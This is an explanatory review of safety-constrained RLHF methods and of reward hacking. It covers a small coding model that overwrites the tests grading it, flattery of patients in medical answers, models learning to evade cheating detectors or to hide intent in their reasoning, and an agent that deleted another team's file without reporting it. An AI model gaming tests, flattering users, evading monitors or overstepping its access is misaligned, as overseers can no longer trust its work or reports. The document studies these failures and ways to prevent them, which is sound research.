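The reviewers still rated about one answer in ten unsafe, but the new method also made unsafe answers less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results support the method as a whole, but they do not show that multiplying is better than adding. The new training also taught the model to give partial answers before reinforcement learning began and rewarded constructive refusals, and Yuan and colleagues did not test a weighted sum with those changes. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but is designed to make refusals more informative.

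### Safe RLHF and the limit on average cost

An earlier method, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), set a limit on harm instead. Annotators labeled each answer as safe or unsafe, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. Separating the questions made them agree more often, on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

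The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harm rankings and safety labels. Training pushes the cost of answers labeled unsafe above 0 and the cost of those labeled safe below it, which sets a zero point that rankings alone can't provide.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but found this hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to maximise helpfulness under this limit, and adjusted the weight on cost with the Lagrangian method from the dialogue experiment. Training took three rounds, and before the second and third they searched for new prompts that provoked harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model more helpful than the original.

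They also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other, and the middle weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable weight.

A toy example in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* helps to explain why fixed weights are hard to choose. A model can give a risky answer with a helpfulness of 1 or a cautious one with a helpfulness of 0. Their safety scores are −0.7 and 0.3, and the average safety score must be at least 0, so the model may give the risky answer at most 30% of the time. The starting model already does so exactly 30% of the time, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.05. Lambert's formula for the best policy gives these results:

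| Weight on safety | Share of risky answers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 30% |
| 1.1 | 5% |

Here, a fixed weight can produce the same policy as the limit, but only if the weight is almost exactly right. A fixed weight could not do this for the cleaning robot because of ties, which the KL penalty removes.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this fact to avoid retraining the model. They show that, under mild conditions, the limit determines a single weight. Raising the weight never raises the average cost, so the method can find it by repeatedly halving a range, using a small set of prompts. The method then draws several answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest helpfulness minus weighted cost.

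### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

A limit on average safety allows some answers to be harmful if others are safe enough. In the first example, if safety had to average at least 0.9, the best policy would give the harmful full answer one time in ten and the partial answer otherwise. Its average helpfulness would be 0.64, compared with 0.6 for always giving the partial answer.

When a limit applies to average cost, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 although the second answer is unsafe. They also trained a model that began with an average cost below the limit but gave unsafe answers nearly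 half the time. Training with the average limit did not make it safer.

Their remedy replaces each negative cost with 0 before averaging. The two costs become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the very safe answer no longer offsets the unsafe one. This made unsafe answers less common in their experiments. In theory, a heavy enough penalty on these costs enforces the limit on every answer, but in practice the result depends on how well the cost model detects harm.

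### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the weight fixed but apply the penalty only when the average cost exceeds its limit, d:

objective = average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d)

Below the limit, the penalty is zero, so the model has no incentive to become more cautious. Above it, each extra unit of cost subtracts λ points. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective is at least as helpful as the best policy that obeys the limit, and that it exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. For rewards from 0 to 10 and a tolerated excess of 0.1, λ must be at least 100. The printed proof relies on the average reward not being negative. For rewards from −10 to 10, the same argument would need a λ of 200.

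The guarantee still concerns the average, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not solve the problem that Peng and colleagues identified. Pandit and colleagues' costs lie between 0 and 1, so no answer can be as far below the limit as −10. But if the limit is 0.5, an answer with a cost of 0 can offset one with a cost of 1.

They also replaced the Safe RLHF cost model, arguing that it reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. The old model rated as unsafe an answer that advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith or wait. They trained the new one only on safe/unsafe labels, without rankings. Human reviewers then judged answers from models trained with each combination.

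| Cost model | Training objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable weight | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adjustable weight | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model alone helped more than the new objective alone, and the two together helped far more than either. The prompts came from the team's own test set, which includes many attempts to trick the model. In a separate test by the team, the Safe RLHF cost model wrongly flagged 422 of 466 safe answers. That implies an overall accuracy of 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues had reported 85% to 96% for theirs, so the two teams probably applied the model differently.

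A fixed penalty can still be too large. With λ at 30, all the plotted answers fell in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. Pandit and colleagues chose their final λ by trial and error rather than from the theorem.

### A test before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness of Safe RLHF. Its average cost is an estimate from a sample of answers, and a lucky sample can make an unsafe model look safe. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and tests the trained model on them. It calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

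upper bound = sample average + t × standard deviation / √n

Here n is the number of test answers, and t depends on the confidence required (about 1.65 for 95%). Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 2. With 400 answers, the upper bound is 0.065, so the program rejects the model and reports "No Solution Found". With 1,600 answers, the bound is −0.018, and the model passes. Training uses a stricter limit than the test, so that the model is more likely to pass.

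At 95% confidence, HC-RLHF has at most a 5% chance of returning a model that breaks the limit. That guarantee covers only the average cost as measured by the cost model, so it would miss harms that the cost model fails to detect. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that gave Safe RLHF a natural zero, so it is harder to say what a limit of 0 means.

### Training that settles down

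If an adjustable weight keeps swinging, as it did in one of the dialogue runs, the final model may be unsafe. In the toy example with two answers, the standard updates never settle. The optimistic method adjusts the weight using twice the latest excess cost minus the previous one. If the excess falls from 0.10 to 0.04, the result is −0.02, so the weight starts to fall before the cost reaches the limit.

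The full convergence proof applies only to a model that could represent any policy. For a neural network, the researchers prove under further assumptions that the final policy ends up near the best one. In their language-model test, the optimistic method kept to the safety limit while the standard one did worse. They deliberately chose large update steps that make the standard method unstable, so the test does not show how much the optimistic method helps at ordinary settings.

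### The size of the models tested

| Method | What it restrains | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | Alpaca-7B |
| Peng and colleagues' method | Each answer's cost above 0 | Alpaca-7B, Llama 3.2 3B |
| Fixed penalty above the limit | Average cost above the limit | 7 billion parameters |
| HC-RLHF | Upper bound on average cost | Three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters |
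| Optimistic updates | Average cost | Alpaca-7B |
| Safe-completions | Each answer, through the product | A model similar to o4-mini, and GPT-5 |

Only safe-completions was tested on the kind of models companies sell. The other methods mostly started from models with little safety training, such as Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to more than half of Dai and colleagues' test prompts. A large model that already refuses most dangerous requests has less room to improve, and its remaining failures may be the hardest for a cost model to detect.

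## Penalising a coding model for detected cheating

A limit on harmful answers works only as well as the cost model that detects them. Coding tasks let researchers study that dependence more precisely, because a program can check afterwards whether a model solved a problem or cheated. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), presented at ICLR, compares remedies in two settings where a model can increase its reward by cheating. In one, the model writes code and can overwrite the tests that grade it. In the other, it answers patients' medical questions and earns part of its reward for flattery. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) describe the coding experiments in detail in *Steering RL Training*.

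### A grader that the model can replace

The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and it worked on programming exercises. It earned 3 points for code that passed the tests and 0.5 points for code in the right format. The prompt mentioned the name of the function that runs the tests. If the model's answer contained a function with the same name, that function replaced the real one and could approve any code. The researchers counted an answer as cheating if it passed only the model's own tests.

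Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of answers. It solved about 20% of the training problems, so an honest attempt earned an average of 1.1 points (0.5 + 0.2 × 3), while a successful cheat earned 3.5. In every run, the model found the loophole within about 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it cheated on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it overwrote the tests even though its solution was correct.

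The researchers tried three remedies:

- a penalty, which subtracted 3 points from every answer that a detector flagged
- exclusion, which dropped flagged answers so that they had no effect on training
- inoculation prompting, which added an instruction inviting the model to cheat during training and removed it before testing, in the hope that the model would not cheat without it.

The first two need a detector. The table shows their results with a perfect detector, which ran the real tests on every answer. The reference model was trained without the loophole.

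| Remedy | Cheating after training | Coding performance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | About 0% | Above the reference |
| Exclusion | 0.9% | Above the reference |
| Inoculation prompting | Low in some runs, almost total in others | Lowest with the prompt that protected best |

The team was surprised that two remedies beat the reference and could not explain why. Each result rests on three runs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) later used ten runs of 400 steps in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, and exclusion failed in four of them, even with a perfect detector.

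Excluding the answers that counted as cheating encouraged the model to overwrite the tests, because of the answers that were left in. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it overwrites the tests. Wrong answers that overwrite the tests count as cheating and are excluded, while correct ones stay in and earn 3.5 points each. Overwriting therefore seems to earn 3.5 on average, against 1.1 for honest attempts, so training encourages it. Under the penalty, the wrong answers stay in and earn 0.5 points each, so overwriting also averages 1.1.

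*Countdown-Code* (2026) compared penalties with inoculation prompts on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. All the remedies brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties did better than smaller ones. The prompts worked faster, but the penalties preserved more of the model's ability to do the task.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Real detectors miss some cheats. Suppose cheating earns 1 point when the detector misses it and costs a penalty P when the detector catches it. Honest work succeeds 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 on average. If the detector catches 30% of cheats, cheating is worth

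0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × P

With a penalty of 1, the expected reward for cheating is 0.4, which is still higher than for honest work. The two are equal at P = 1.33, and any larger penalty makes cheating the worse option. In general, if the detector catches a share d of cheats and honest work succeeds with probability s, the penalty has to exceed (1 − d − s)/d.

| Share of cheats caught | Penalty needed if honest work succeeds 30% of the time | Penalty needed if honest work never succeeds |
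|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 9 |
| 30% | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 1 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.11 |

A zero means that withholding the reward when cheating is detected is enough. The last column matters because a model will face some problems it cannot solve, and it loses nothing by cheating on those. A penalty set for the average problem is too small for the hardest ones.

One of the 2025 runs failed in this way. Its detector was right 90% of the time, and the 3-point penalty only cancelled the 3 points for passing the tests, which corresponds to P = 0 in the example. A caught cheat earned 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer. Cheating therefore averaged 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points. As a result, training reinforced cheating on problems the model would otherwise have got wrong. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1.

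In the 2026 experiments by Wong and colleagues, honest attempts at solvable problems still earned a higher average reward than cheating, at about 1.25 points after accounting for false alarms, compared with the same 0.8 for cheating.

Easier problems also reduced cheating when there was no detector. All the runs on the standard problems ended in cheating, but only 60% did on an easier set that the model initially solved 49% of the time. Doubling the length of training on the easier set changed little. The researchers suggest that frequent honest successes reinforce honest problem-solving before the model discovers the loophole. Deterrence cannot explain the difference, because undetected cheating earns a higher average reward than honest work on any problem that the model sometimes fails.

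### What false alarms cost

Suppose the detector also flags a share f of honest answers, and each flagged answer loses P and earns nothing, even if it is correct. Honest work is then worth 0.3 × (1 − f) − f × P. If the detector still catches 30% of cheats, false alarms raise the penalty needed to deter cheating and lower the value of honest work at that penalty.

| Honest answers flagged | Penalty needed | Value of honest work at that penalty |
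|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.33 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 1.66 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 2.15 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 4.60 | −0.68 |

Once the detector flags more than about 11% of honest answers, any penalty large enough to deter cheating gives honest work a negative expected reward. If giving up earns a reward of 0, it becomes the best policy, as standing still did for the walking robots. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, the detector flags honest and dishonest answers equally often, and no penalty deters cheating.

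In the 2026 coding runs, when the researchers doubled the maximum penalty to 6 points and scaled it to the detector's score, so that most answers lost points, the model collapsed in 40% of runs, giving almost no correct answers. In one collapsed run they examined, nearly all the flagged answers were false alarms. Overall, only 12 of 670 runs collapsed this way.

False alarms do less harm under exclusion, because a wrongly flagged answer is wasted but not punished. In the 2025 experiments, exclusion left coding performance 2.3 points higher than penalties did at the same detector accuracy. Penalties were better at stopping cheating. Across all the detectors, cheating rose above 20% in four exclusion runs and one penalty run. One exclusion run failed after the detector began dropping more than half of the answers. Correct answers were rare, so the few cheats the detector missed dominated the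 remaining answers.

A single accuracy figure does not show this trade-off. The least accurate detector in 2025, a language model that judged the answers, was right only about half the time during training. It still caught 85% to 95% of cheats, and using it as a penalty gave real protection against cheating but clearly reduced the trained model's coding ability.

### Flattery in medical answers

The medical setting uses patients' questions from an online forum, with a physician's reply to each. Wong and colleagues added a leading question that suggested a diagnosis that was right half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with the physician, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient, and 0 otherwise.

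A correct answer always earned the most, but the model initially got only about 25% of the training questions right. Because half of the patient's suggestions were right, a model that always agreed would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 points. Even with no reward for flattery, it would average 0.5.

The first detector the researchers tried was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Using it as a penalty did not reduce flattery. At a strict setting, the probe caught only 18% of flattering answers. The looser setting in their best version caught 75% but also flagged 48% of the other answers.

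They made the looser setting workable by excluding flagged answers instead of penalising them, and added easier questions. Flattery fell by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points. With a stronger language model as judge, a lower threshold and easier questions, a penalty reduced flattery by 23 points with no loss of accuracy.

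### Learning to avoid detection

A model can avoid penalties by no longer cheating or by cheating in ways the detector misses, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating did not stop most of the cheating and made the model hide its intent. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning. This kind of pressure differs from the length penalties described earlier.

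Wong and colleagues found a similar problem with detectors that read only the answer or the model's internal activity. Most of the coding runs with an ordinary probe or judge still ended in cheating, and the detectors became less accurate as training went on. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs they examined. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers, so adding a second judge may not help much.

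The pattern of a detector's mistakes seems to matter more than their number. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random worked at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. Random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn, unlike consistent ones.

The evidence does not show that evasion is inevitable. More capable judges started with about the same accuracy as the ordinary judge but lost less of it. With the best one, the model solved 19.4% of test problems after training, compared with 12.7% with the ordinary judge. A probe trained on examples of this cheat suppressed it, although the model still partly adapted to the probe in new runs. Larger penalties prevented more cheating but also put more pressure on the model to adapt. With probes, exclusion removed that pressure, though the model could still exploit mistakes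 the probe had made from the start.

These results all come from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers, in settings with a known loophole. Larger models may adapt more skilfully, and developers rarely know in advance which cheat to look for.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a KL penalty for changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, and uses no cheating detector. The penalty does not apply to the answer. Cheating stayed under 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

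### How often leading models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

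Gray Swan has run this cheating test on 20 models. The figures below also draw on TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
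| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

We cannot tell from the scores whether penalties made the difference, because we do not know how each company trained its models. The scores also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on it with an 11% chance of cheating, ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Gemini and DeepSeek were at 75% and Grok at 78%.

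Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents get many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent with 100 such opportunities a day would cheat about once a day at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, 4 times at Claude Opus 5.5's and 63 times at Gemini 3.8 Flash's.
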